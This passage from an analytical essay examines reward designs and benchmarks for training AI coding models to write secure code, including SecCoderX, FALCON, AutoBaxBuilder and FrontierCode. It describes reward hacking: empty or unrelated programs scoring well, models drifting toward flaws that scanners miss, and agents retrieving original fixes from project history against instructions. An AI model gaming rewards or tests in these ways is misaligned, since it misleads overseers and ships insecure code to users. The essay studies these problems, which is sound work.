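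- Similarity, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the old program's structure the new one keeps. It ignores the names of variables and functions.

The reward does not involve running the code. Length and similarity are used as proxies for function, assuming that a program with much the same shape as the old one probably still does the same job. The product in the last term makes the two goals depend on each other, as in a conjunctive reward. The table shows five cases, all with the correct format.

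| Program | Vulnerability | Length | Similarity | Last term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, close to the old answer | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 0 | 1 | any | 0 | 2 |
| Empty, so "secure" | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| Unrelated code of the right length, "secure" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Secure, but 60% longer | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | −7.2 | −6.2 |

The first three cases show what the researchers intended. A secure program that keeps the old structure gets the most reward, an insecure one gets a little for keeping that structure, and the empty program that exploited the scanner-only reward gets a penalty.

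The other two are weak points in the design. Code unrelated to the request can get 6, three times the score of a working program with a flaw, if it has the right number of lines and the judge finds nothing wrong. A careful repair can get the lowest score of all. The original `read_from_folder` has five lines, including the import, and the repaired version has eight, an increase of 60%, so if its similarity is 0.8, the repaired version gets −6.2 and the leaking one gets 2. If the count includes the blank line after the import, the increase is exactly 50% and the repaired version gets 7.6. Longer programs have more room for added checks, but a reward that drops this sharply can give a low score to a good repair of a short function.

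The reference answer is also what the model wrote before training, so if that answer was wrong, the similarity reward reinforces the mistake. At best, this reward preserves the code's existing function, and any improvement in programming ability has to come from another source.

### How much SecCoderX improved the code

The researchers evaluated SecCoderX on CWEval and CyberSecEval and averaged the two results. Safety is the share of programs that pass the benchmark's own security checker. The combined score is the average function score, with insecure programs counted as 0. The table compares SecCoderX with its predecessors on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

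| Method | Safety | Function | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

ProSec and SafeCoder both left the model worse off than no security training. The researchers had to reproduce ProSec for this model with data its developers had prepared for CodeLlama, which may have put it at a disadvantage. SecCoderX raised safety by 6.4 points and lowered functionality by one point. The "10%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative, since the combined score rose by 3.4 percentage points from 32.5%. The 14-billion-parameter version of the same model scores 41.8% without security training, so choosing the larger model helped more than the security reward did.

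Most of the gain came from CyberSecEval, where the combined score rose from 32.0% to 37.3%. CyberSecEval relies on a scanner and has no functional tests, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade function. On CWEval, which runs the code, the results were mixed:

| Model | CWEval combined, before | After SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 30.4% | 34.3% |
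| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 19.0% | 18.1% |

There is one program for each of 119 tasks, so a change of one point is about one program. Only the smallest model's result looks like a real gain, and even that is four or five programs.

An example in the paper suggests why the two benchmarks disagree. The task was to write a C function that adds a slash to the end of a text. The original model used `strcpy` and `strcat`, which copy without checking for space. After training, the model measured the text once and copied exactly that many characters. Checkers often flag `strcpy` with good reason, but here the original model had reserved enough memory for the longer text. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could exploit the first version only if the text grew between the measuring and the copying, so the new version is better style but only slightly more secure.

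### Which parts of the reward mattered

The researchers also removed one part of the reward at a time and retrained the seven-billion-parameter model. The table shows how each version's results differed from those with the full reward, in percentage points.

| Part removed | Safety | Function | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | −6.0 | +3.4 | −2.6 |
| Length | −5.7 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| Similarity | +2.0 | −5.6 | +0.5 |
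| Format | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Safety barely improved without the judge's verdict. Removing the length term did nearly as much harm, which is surprising because that term is meant to protect function. The researchers suggest that it keeps the model looking for small repairs to its old answer, and that secure versions are easier to find that way.

The combined score was slightly higher without similarity or format, though differences of half a point are probably noise. Larger changes appeared on CWEval, where removing similarity lowered the function score from 56.1% to 47.0% but raised the combined score from 34.3% to 37.0%. The programs that stopped working must have been mostly insecure ones, which the combined score doesn't count anyway. A developer who reviews and repairs a model's code might still have found them useful. A combined score can therefore hide a loss of function, just as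 separate scores can hide broken code, so evaluations need to report the function, security and combined scores.

### What a scanner or judge can't see

The crudest way to game a security score is to write an empty program, and functional tests or a length limit stop this. A model can also game the score more subtly, without empty programs, because a scanner gives the same score to a secure program and to an insecure one whose flaw it misses. Training therefore makes both more common.

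Scanners miss a great deal. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, CodeQL caught only 34% of the insecure programs written for CWEval and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. Suppose that all of a model's programs work, that 40% are insecure, and that the model trains on a conjunctive reward with CodeQL as its security check. The formula used above then predicts these shares:

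| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that CodeQL passes | 76% | 98% |
| Programs that are insecure | 40% | 35% |
| Insecure programs if the check were perfect | 40% | 3% |

The rate of insecure code measured by the scanner has fallen almost to zero, while the true rate has hardly changed. Selection alone can cause this, even if the model has no information about the scanner, because insecure programs written in styles the scanner misses get the full reward. The calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes that the insecure programs don't shift further towards those styles.

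Security scanners can disagree widely about the same code. When Dai and colleagues checked programs from a model tuned with SafeCoder, CodeQL passed 99% of them, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. They then read 44 programs from another model by hand and found that each scanner had missed flaws in 12 to 19 of them. Language models made the opposite mistake and raised false alarms in nearly half of the cases, including a warning about secrets leaking through a log that the program didn't have.

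False alarms matter for SecCoderX because its judge is a language model. The judge catches 81% of vulnerable programs, but its precision is 59%, so about four in ten of the programs it flags are secure. If half of the programs in its test sets are vulnerable, as expected in sets built from code before and after a repair, the judge wrongly flags about 55% of the secure ones. A secure program that resembles the old answer would then get the full 7.6 only 45% of the time, and an equally similar insecure program would get it 19% of the time. Their average rewards would be about 4.5 and 3.0, so the judge's errors would cut the difference from 5.6 points to less than 1.5.

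Random errors of this kind slow learning but don't misdirect it, because the secure program still gets a higher reward on average. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the judge tends to give higher scores to code with plenty of validation or familiar safe function names, the model can learn to add those whether or not they stop an attack.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* tested whether this happens. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO, using a reward that gave equal weight to the share of functional tests passed and a security score. In one set-up, the security score came from REAL's scanner. In another, it came from *SecCodePRM* (2026), a learned judge that scores a program step by step as the model writes it. The researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds and measured func-sec@1 on held-out tasks.

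Every model's training reward rose steadily, but the held-out scores lagged behind. For the three-billion-parameter models, func-sec@1 began to fall late in training while the reward kept rising. Their final func-sec@1 was 38.8% with REAL's scanner and 29.5% with SecCodePRM. The larger models reached 57.1% and 54.5% and showed the problem less clearly. Averaging the two security scores, so that each might catch what the other missed, gave 38.0% for the smaller model and 56.9% for the larger, no better than REAL's scanner alone. The researchers were promoting a rival reward and had reason to look for weaknesses in these two. Still, the result is what one would expect if both signals depend on reading the code and miss some of the same flaws.

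The pattern extends beyond these systems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code and found that relying on a single automated signal encourages gaming. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam also reran 66 of the techniques on one current model, Gemma 4 31B, and compared them with a simple alternative that uses the same amount of compute to write several programs and keep the one that comes first in a scanner-weighted ranking. Only one technique clearly beat this alternative on the quality it was meant to improve, about as many as would be expected by chance. The security techniques reduced the number of scanner warnings far more often than they raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

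## Can attacks on the code supply the reward?

Attacks on generated code can supply a training reward, and in a direct comparison on small models they led to more secure code than a scanner or a learned judge did. Scanners and judges infer a program's behavior from its text, whereas an attack involves running the program on a hostile input and recording what happens. If the attack succeeds, the program loses its security reward. The weak point is the search for attacks, because a flawed program still earns the full reward if no attack reaches the flaw.

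### How FALCON attacks a program

The main example is FALCON, the method in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, which separates searching for attacks from judging their results. A model that writes an ordinary security test must both think of a hostile input and state what a secure program would return. When GPT-5.4 mini relied on its own security tests in one arm of the repair experiment described earlier, the share of programs that passed those tests rose by 12 percentage points, but the share that passed the benchmark's hidden tests of function and security fell by two.

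In FALCON, an attacker model writes only probes. A probe is a short script that calls the code with a hostile input and records the result, without stating what the result should be. To attack `read_from_folder`, a probe could plant a file containing a unique marker outside the reports folder, ask the function for that file, and record what comes back. FALCON then handles each probe as follows:

1. It rejects the probe if the script replaces the function under attack or performs the sensitive operation itself. For example, a probe that opened the planted file and printed the marker would make a secure function look insecure.
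2. It runs the remaining probes in a sandbox and records the inputs, results, errors, side effects and function calls. If the recorded evidence doesn't trace back to the function under attack, it discards the probe.
3. It checks the record for a crash, such as a memory error, and then against 21 fixed rules that cover 33 CWE types. The rule for path traversal looks for the planted marker in what the function returned, read or wrote.
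4. If the crash check and the rules can't decide, a language model judges the record. FALCON uses this step when it helps a model repair code, but not when it supplies a training reward.

Across 24,515 probes written for SusVibes tasks, the first two steps rejected 11%, mostly because the evidence didn't come from the code under attack.

The crash check and the rules were accurate on CWEval's own labelled tests, catching 97.4% of the violations and wrongly flagging 2.3% of the safe results. Because the benchmark supplied those tests, the figures measure how well FALCON judges an attack, not how often its attacker finds one.

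### Why silence counts as secure

The training reward averages the share of functional tests passed and a security score, as in REAL, the earlier system that combined tests with a scanner. The security score is 0 only if an admitted probe (one that passed the first two steps) produces a violation that the crash check or the rules detect. Otherwise it is 1, even if the evidence is unclear or FALCON rejected every probe. The researchers chose this rule because false alarms would repeatedly penalize correct code and teach the model to write overly defensive programs that do less of what users ask. The table applies the reward to four versions of `read_from_folder`, with one probe that looks for the planted file.

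| Program | Functional tests passed | Result of the probe | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the path, no check | 3 of 3 | returns the marker | 0.50 |
| Resolves the path, then compares | 3 of 3 | raises an error | 1.00 |
| Rejects any name with a slash | 2 of 3 | raises an error | 0.83 |
| Does nothing | 0 of 3 | returns nothing | 0.50 |

A test-passing reward gives the first two programs the same score, but this reward gives the secure one twice as much as the other. It still has the usual weakness of a weighted sum, because the program that does nothing gets as much as the one that works but leaks.

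The rule also makes the result depend heavily on the attacker. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for a conjunctive reward with CodeQL, that all of a model's programs work and 40% are insecure. If probes replace CodeQL as the security check and wrongly flag 2% of the secure programs, training lowers the insecure share to 26% when the probes expose half of the insecure programs, 14% when they expose 80%, and 6% when they expose 95%.

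Attackers differ a good deal in how much they find. Several models attacked code that GPT-5.4 had written for CWEval. GPT-5.4 as attacker exposed a violation in 20% of the tasks with one probe per task, and in 40% with up to 10 to 20 probes. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B went only from 14% to 17%. Telling GPT-5.4 which weakness to look for didn't help, and naming the wrong weakness lowered its success rate from 27% to 17%.

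### Six rewards compared

For the RL experiment, the researchers used REAL's code base and functional reward. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 655 SecCodePLT+ tasks and held back the other 164. Generating new probes at every step would have taken a lot of compute, so they had an attacker model, Qwen3-8B, generate a fixed set for each training task in advance, based on the untrained models' solutions.

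The six settings differed only in the source of the security score. Three used a single source: REAL's scanner, the learned judge SecCodePRM, or FALCON. The other three averaged two of these sources. The benchmark's own functional and security tests, which were not part of any reward, graded solutions to the held-out tasks. The table shows func-sec@1, with three training runs per setting.

| Security score | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
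|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's scanner | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL's scanner and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |
| FALCON and REAL's scanner | 57.3% | 70.9% |

The larger model solved about 19 more of the 164 tasks when trained with FALCON alone than when trained with REAL's scanner, and about 33 more with the best mixture. All six settings' own training rewards rose steadily, so a developer who watched only that number couldn't have told which setting worked better.

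This is good evidence that a reward from executed attacks transfers better to new tasks than one based on reading the code. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the security score, because none of the six settings used functional tests alone as the reward. The held-out tasks may also resemble the training tasks. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) notes that SeCodePLT, the benchmark behind these tasks, presents each problem in several variants, which could have ended up in both the training and held-out sets.

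### Feedback without retraining

The same attacks can also help a finished model repair its code, as they did for GPT-5.4 mini in the earlier repair experiment. On CWEval, func-sec@1 rose by 24 to 25 points for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 tested. The gain was almost as large on SecCodeBench-V2, a benchmark based mostly on real vulnerabilities.

The gains were much smaller for coding agents on SusVibes, whose tasks come from past security fixes. Averaged over three harnesses, the share of tasks with working, secure code rose by three to five percentage points for each of four models. GPT-5.4's share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, and the insecure share of its working code fell only from 71% to 64%. One possible reason is that the attacker was the same model as the coding agent, so it may have overlooked the same dangers. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar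 pattern in web applications, where repeated repair, checked by functional tests and exploits, worked best on single files and least well on whole projects.

Repairing a flaw also does little to stop agents from introducing the same type of flaw in later tasks. Guo and colleagues showed failing security tests to Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the same Qwen model, and the agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws. In a new session, on a different task where the same type of weakness could arise, they introduced it in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. When the fix stayed in the conversation, the rate fell from 36.7% to 13.9% on a variant of the same problem, but it didn't fall on a different problem with the same weakness.

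To retain what an agent learns from attacks, Guo and colleagues built a written library of security principles that the agent reads before every task, rather than changing the model's weights with a reward. The library starts from published guidance, and the system rewrites a principle when the agent fails a security test. It keeps the new version only if fresh runs produce more secure code with almost no loss of function. With this library, the rate of repeated weaknesses fell to 11.5%. On new problems, the secure share of working code rose from about 80% to between 97% and 99%. Executed attacks can therefore improve an agent without training, although these results come from short tasks in one benchmark, where improvement is easier than in a repository.

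### Where would enough tasks come from?

Rewards of this kind need thousands of tasks on which a security failure is possible, along with reliable functional tests. AutoBaxBuilder, the system that von Arx and colleagues built to extend the web-backend benchmark BaxBench, generates such tasks from nothing:

1. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, invents a backend service and writes a specification. Four models then write sample solutions.
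2. GPT-5 writes functional tests. If a solution fails one, either the solution or the test could be wrong. The system therefore first repairs the solutions using only their error logs, so that they can't adapt to a faulty test. It then compares the results across all the solutions to decide whether to change a test or a solution.
3. GPT-5 looks for possible weaknesses in the working solutions and writes an exploit for each. To check the exploit, it adds the flaw to a secure solution or removes it from an insecure one, working from a description of the flaw and not from the exploit. The exploit must then tell the two versions apart.

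To test the system, von Arx and colleagues had it write new tests for BaxBench's 28 scenarios and compared them with the experts' tests. The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of the solutions. Some of the disagreement arose because the experts had written two faulty tests and two ambiguous specifications. Among 2,227 working solutions, the generated exploits missed 164 insecure ones that the experts' exploits had caught. They most often missed passwords stored in readable form, because none of GPT-5's suggested attacks looked inside the database. In 74% of the missed cases, the system had dropped a candidate attack because the exploit didn't reliably separate secure from insecure solutions.

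Four reviewers also examined a sample of 12 scenarios. They judged 97% of the exploits sound but only 71% thorough, and they often disagreed about what counted as thorough.

A scenario costs about $3.90 and takes two hours of computing. A person then needs about 15 minutes to check it, compared with three hours to write one by hand. Since each scenario can be set in 14 web frameworks, 10,000 tasks would cost roughly $2,800 and take 180 hours to check. But the 14 versions share the same attacks, so the 10,000 tasks are closer to 700 different security problems, all in web backends.

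Von Arx and colleagues suggest using these tasks for reinforcement learning, and *SecureVibe* does so, together with tasks built from past repairs. It first fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B on examples of secure coding, planning and testing, and then applied GRPO. A solution earned 1 for passing both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 for passing only the functional ones, and a negative reward for failing both. On 420 held-out AutoBaxBuilder tasks, the share of working, secure solutions rose from 18.5% to 32.2% after fine-tuning and to 33.9% after RL. RL's added gain there is small enough to be chance. RL added more on 140 BaxBench tasks with weaknesses absent from training, where the share rose from 10.7% to 13.6% after fine-tuning and to 17.9% after RL.

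The gains were probably modest because the model seldom succeeded. About 30% of its attempts on the AutoBaxBuilder tasks earned the full reward, compared with 15% on the tasks from real repositories. For dangerous file uploads, no attempt earned it, so RL had no successful example to reinforce. *SecureVibe* got better results on repository tasks by showing a copy of the model a security hint and training the original to respond as the copy did.

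Real repositories can supply more varied tasks, but many past security fixes came without tests. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write the missing tests, producing 679 training tasks that cover 177 CWE types. The agents described what an attacker could achieve and tested for that effect rather than for the original developer's repair. Both the new tests and the human-written ones rejected more than 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but the human-written tests also rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, compared with 2.8% for the new tests. On 33 tasks, the human-written tests rejected every secure solution, so a reward based on them would have given a model no credit for solving the problem. Both sets of tests may be less accurate than these rates suggest, because Wang and colleagues accepted a verdict as correct whenever the two sets agreed, which hides any flaw that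 both missed.

Such tasks also give agents a new way to cheat, by finding the original developer's solution. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 runs on SusVibes and found that agents had done this in 16% of them, mostly through the project's history, despite being told not to. A reward for passing the security tests would reinforce that behaviour, so the AuraForge tasks omit the history and leftover copies of the solution, and block network commands.

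Wang and colleagues have so far used the tasks only for fine-tuning and leave RL to future work. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful solutions. On SusVibes, the share of its code that was both working and secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. The share that worked, secure or not, rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, so most of the improvement was in getting code to work.

### Flaws that attacks rarely reach

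FALCON's design prevents it from detecting some flaws. A probe must give the same result every time, so the attacker may not write one that depends on the clock. That rules out detecting the flaw in Django's `verify_password`, which lets someone learn which accounts exist by timing the replies. It also makes it hard to detect flaws that let someone swap a file between the security check and the moment the program opens it.

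Access control is difficult for a different reason. A program should return a private album to its owner but not to a stranger, yet it may do exactly the same thing in both cases. FALCON's rule therefore applies only if the task specifies who may see what, which ordinary feature requests often don't. Attacks can work when the specification is explicit, and access control was among the weaknesses on which *SecureVibe* gained most from RL on BaxBench.

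For resource exhaustion, the problem is deciding what counts as a successful attack. Some of AutoBaxBuilder's exploits send many requests at once and measure memory use, but a secure server also uses more memory when it is busy. The AutoBaxBuilder scores given earlier therefore leave such exploits out.

Fixed probes are unreliable even for the weaknesses they cover. The model never sees the probes, but it gets full credit for any repair that stops them, including one that a slightly different attack would defeat. In the earlier table of repairs to `read_from_folder`, deleting every `../` from the name stopped two of the four attacks, so a probe set limited to those two would reward it as highly as a real fix. The probes in the RL experiment also targeted the untrained models' solutions, which may differ greatly from the code produced after 50 passes through the tasks.

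The natural remedy is to write new probes as the model changes, which FALCON's developers propose for future work. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a separate test-writing model alongside the coding model, and the test writer reads each program before writing tests for it. In a variant where one model does both jobs, it can't see the programs when it writes tests, because it might write trivial ones for its own code. It then writes the same general tests for every solution, and these expose fewer specific mistakes. *Code-A1* deals with functional mistakes, but the same reasoning should apply to probes. New tasks would help too. The agents in *SecProbe* (2026) research a type of weakness and then design an application around it, with exploits and functional tests.

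Some evidence supports mixing signals. A scanner can flag a dangerous line that no probe reaches, and a probe can expose a flaw that the scanner has no rule for. This would explain why adding FALCON helped both REAL's scanner and SecCodePRM, while combining those two did not help. It is unclear which of them works better with FALCON, since the scanner did better with the smaller model and SecCodePRM, the learned judge, did better with the larger one.

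Held-out security tests don't improve the reward, but they show when it has stopped working, as they did for the smaller models trained with REAL's scanner or SecCodePRM. A developer could use them to stop training in time, but would then need separate tests to measure the final result. Training many versions and keeping the one with the best held-out score also optimizes against those tests, though more slowly than training on them directly.

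## What would change if published benchmarks counted security?

Santos de Moura and colleagues note that programmers choose models from leaderboards, which rank them mainly by functional tests and rarely consider security. If AI companies published security scores beside their coding scores, buyers could see differences between models that functional tests miss, and the companies would have more reason to train for secure code. The benefit would depend on how well the scores measure security, because a company can train on a benchmark's tasks, and a test that covers only a few weaknesses can make a model look safer than it is.

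### What companies publish now

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Sol came within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has one section on cleaner code style and another on cybersecurity capabilities.

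In such documents, "cybersecurity" usually means skill at finding or exploiting flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the company's safety testing, tracks it as a potentially dangerous capability, along with biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement. System cards for Claude, Kimi and GLM models report a similar skill, measured on a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. For each vulnerability, an agent must write an input that triggers the flaw.

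A model's score for exploiting security flaws can't stand in for a score for writing secure code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench for the model, but in the Agent Security League, 59% of the model's working solutions were insecure.

Cannavale and colleagues noted that OpenAI relied on functional benchmarks to present GPT-5.2, and they found a similar omission at Meta. The model card for Meta's Llama 4 described extensive red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, to keep the model from enabling catastrophic cyberattacks, but it included no systematic assessment of whether the model's own code was secure.

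More recently, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made its model SWE-2 by giving further RL to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares the two models on FrontierCode 1.1, DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench, where SWE-2 scored between 4.5 and 5.8 points higher. The results table contains no security benchmark. Adding one would have come close to giving outsiders a comparison they lack, of a large commercial model's security before and after RL on coding tasks.

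Cost is not much of an obstacle. Santos de Moura and colleagues used eight proprietary models to generate 95,200 programs, 100 per model for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, on a budget of $600.

### What FrontierCode checks

FrontierCode is the most prominent attempt to grade more than passing tests. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark built around the question of whether a project's maintainer would merge the model's change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Graders check whether the change:

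- solves the problem
- leaves existing features working
- passes the project's build and style checks
- comes with tests that would have failed before the change
- touches only what it needs to
- follows the project's conventions and is readable.

Tests cover the first points, and a language model reviews code quality. Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other change gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

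Security isn't on the list, but it can be tested in other ways. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added security patches as a type of task, so some tasks directly ask the agent to fix a vulnerability. It also has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on "thoroughness", which covers conditions that an agent should infer. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in one place should also fix the same bug in a parallel piece of code. Suppose a company reports the leak in `read_from_folder`, and another function opens invoices in the same unsafe way. A patch that fixed only `read_from_folder` would pass an ordinary test of the reported bug, but a thoroughness criterion could fail it.

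An ordinary feature request is a harder case, because the grading depends on whether the maintainer thought of the danger, and maintainers often don't. One of Cognition's automated audits found a vulnerability in a project's own solution to a task, and the company reported it to the maintainers. Every task in SusVibes starts from a feature that a real project accepted with a security flaw in it. Whether a maintainer would merge a change is therefore a good test of quality, but it doesn't catch vulnerabilities that the maintainer would miss.

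FrontierCode's optional limit on how many lines or files a change touches could work against security. A maintainer can make the limit a blocker, and an agent that adds a security check nobody requested might exceed it. Cognition doesn't report how often this happens, and a limit with some slack would allow the three extra lines in the repaired `read_from_folder`.

The published score also mixes security with everything else. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch of FrontierCode 2.0 with 45.5%, but that score doesn't show how often its patches failed on security, because a patch that opens a security hole gets the same 0 as one that doesn't compile. Cognition could separate these failures by reporting how many patches passed every blocker except security. That figure would be close to a conditional vulnerability rate for code that is otherwise ready to merge.

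### Counting only code that works and is secure

Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that companies publish func-sec@k and the functionality-security gap next to the functional scores of every new version. Measurements by Cannavale and colleagues show how much this could change a comparison. The table's first column is the sum of the published func-sec@10 and the gap.

| Model | Works (func@10) | Works and is secure (func-sec@10) |
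|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.7% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.2% | 64% |

The three models score within 3.5 points of each other on function, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first. Their joint scores span 17.5 points, and GPT-5.2 is first. The joint score would also stay useful for longer, since a benchmark stops separating models once they all score near the maximum.

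A joint score alone also wouldn't show whether a model scored badly because its code fails or because its code is insecure, and a buyer would want to know which. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Google's newest flagship had clearly narrowed the gap at 50 attempts but not at one, so Santos de Moura and colleagues advise reporting both results. A company that could choose would have an incentive to publish the more flattering one.

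### Comparing each weakness with the last version

A model's average can improve while it gets worse on a specific weakness. DeepSeek's flagships narrowed the gap overall, but on tasks that involve loading stored data from an untrusted source (CWE-502), almost all the working code from the newest DeepSeek models was insecure. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code with integer overflows (CWE-190) more often than any other family's newest model, though its predecessor had almost never done so. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore propose that companies compare each new model with its predecessor on every weakness before release. Programmers who upgrade could then see which kinds of code need fresh review.

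Such a report needs more tasks than current benchmarks have, since CWEval has only one or two for several of its 31 weaknesses. Systems that generate tasks automatically could supply more. A company that tested all 31 weaknesses for a significant change at the usual 5% threshold would also expect one or two false alarms per release even if nothing had changed. It could retest any flagged weakness on new tasks before drawing conclusions.

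Companies could also use the report to decide which security weaknesses to train on. For log injection and response splitting, which almost no model handles well, Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest adding examples to the kind of security fine-tuning that SafeCoder uses. But SafeCoder also made CodeLlama worse at writing working code, so a company that published only the security rates could claim progress after making its model less useful.

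### Adding security tests to repository benchmarks

The third proposal is to attack the patches that models write for benchmarks like SWE-bench. This would measure how often agents introduce flaws in everyday work, which benchmarks built from past vulnerabilities can't do. The attacks would have to run on every patch, because SWE-bench can skip a project's existing security tests.

Flaws in ordinary patches seem to be rare, which makes them hard to benchmark. In the audit by Sajadi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano introduced confirmed vulnerabilities in three of 2,294 issues, and OpenHands, the worst of the agents, in 11. At those rates, a benchmark with 500 tasks would catch about one flawed patch from GPT-5.4 nano and two from OpenHands. Nearly every model would score above 99%, and the differences between them would be mostly luck. The audit relied on scanners, which miss many flaws, so testing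 the patches with attacks might find more.

A low rate of flaws can still matter when agents write a large share of a company's code. At the audit's rates, 10,000 patches from GPT-5.4 nano would include about 13 flawed ones, and 10,000 from OpenHands would include about 48. A repository benchmark would be most informative if it reported two separate figures, one for new flaws across a very large number of ordinary tasks and one for working, secure solutions on features where security matters. A combined average would let good results on the easy tasks hide poor results on the hard ones.

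### Training on the test

Once a security score becomes a selling point, companies will train for it, which is the purpose up to a point. A company that trained its models to write code that removes line breaks from log messages would make that code safer, even if its motive was a benchmark score. The harm comes when a model learns the benchmark's particular tasks and attacks, so that its score rises but its other code gets no safer.

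Lu and colleagues keep FrontierCode's tasks private for this reason, while letting other companies have their models evaluated. Replacing the tasks also helps. When Cognition moved from version 1.1 to version 2.0, its own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to sixth among the eight models it listed. The harder test is enough to explain the drop, since the new tasks are larger and have stricter criteria, and Kimi K3, from which Cognition built SWE-2, fell by just as much. The drop therefore need not mean that SWE-2 had specialized in the older kind of task.

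A drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't rerun them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, for instance, takes its results from Cognition's own leaderboard data.

### Recalling the public fix

Another problem with benchmarks made from past vulnerabilities is that agents can look up the public fixes or remember them. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the organization tried to prevent lookups by hiding each project's history in an obscure folder, giving the agent a new history with a single entry, and blocking five GitHub addresses. These measures don't affect what a model remembers.

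Endor Labs checks for memorized solutions by comparing each one with the original repair and flagging those with a similarity of 0.90 or more for further checks. A flag doesn't prove memorization, because some repairs have only one natural form. For example, any competent programmer who replaces an unsafe YAML loader will write `yaml.safe_load`. Endor Labs also concedes that using remembered knowledge is not necessarily wrong in ordinary engineering, where people do it too.

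FrontierCode partly addresses memorization. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project made, partly because audits kept finding subtle errors in the originals. A model that reproduced the project's own code from memory could therefore fail the stricter criteria.

### Partial lists and different needs

No benchmark covers every weakness, though CWEval includes several of the most serious, such as cross-site scripting (CWE-79), which ranks first in MITRE's Top 25 and lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. A high score would mean only that the benchmark's attacks failed. Benchmarks are therefore better at exposing insecure models than at certifying secure ones, and a company that advertised its code as "95% secure" would be misusing the score.

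Others may object that security needs depend on where the code runs. A script that one person uses on their own laptop doesn't need the path check in `read_from_folder`, because that person can already open every file the script can. A benchmark that penalized the missing check would reward unnecessary code. Task writers can reduce this problem by saying who supplies the input, for example visitors to a public website, without mentioning attacks or defences. The agent then has enough information to work out the danger, as a programmer would.

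Publishing results by weakness would also help because developers have different needs. Cannavale and colleagues found no cross-site scripting in GPT-5.2's working code on the relevant tasks, but out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) in all of it. Llama 4 Scout had exactly the opposite results, though it did badly on a different memory weakness (CWE-120). Someone who builds websites in Python would care much more about cross-site scripting, and someone who writes C would care more about out-of-bounds reads. A single average would hide these differences from both of them.

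### Who keeps the score

Many published security scores come from security vendors, which gain from alarming numbers. AI companies have the opposite incentive, and Cognition both sells a coding agent and grades its competitors. Commercial interest doesn't make a result wrong, and academic researchers with no product to sell have also found a wide gap.

Open records are the best protection against bias on either side. Cannavale and colleagues released their generated programs, test logs and analysis scripts, so others can check whether the programs they counted as insecure really were. Private tasks prevent such checks, but a benchmark could combine a public set that anyone can rerun with a private set held by an organization that sells neither models nor security tools. If the two sets were equally difficult, a model that did much better on the public one would probably have learned the public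 tasks.
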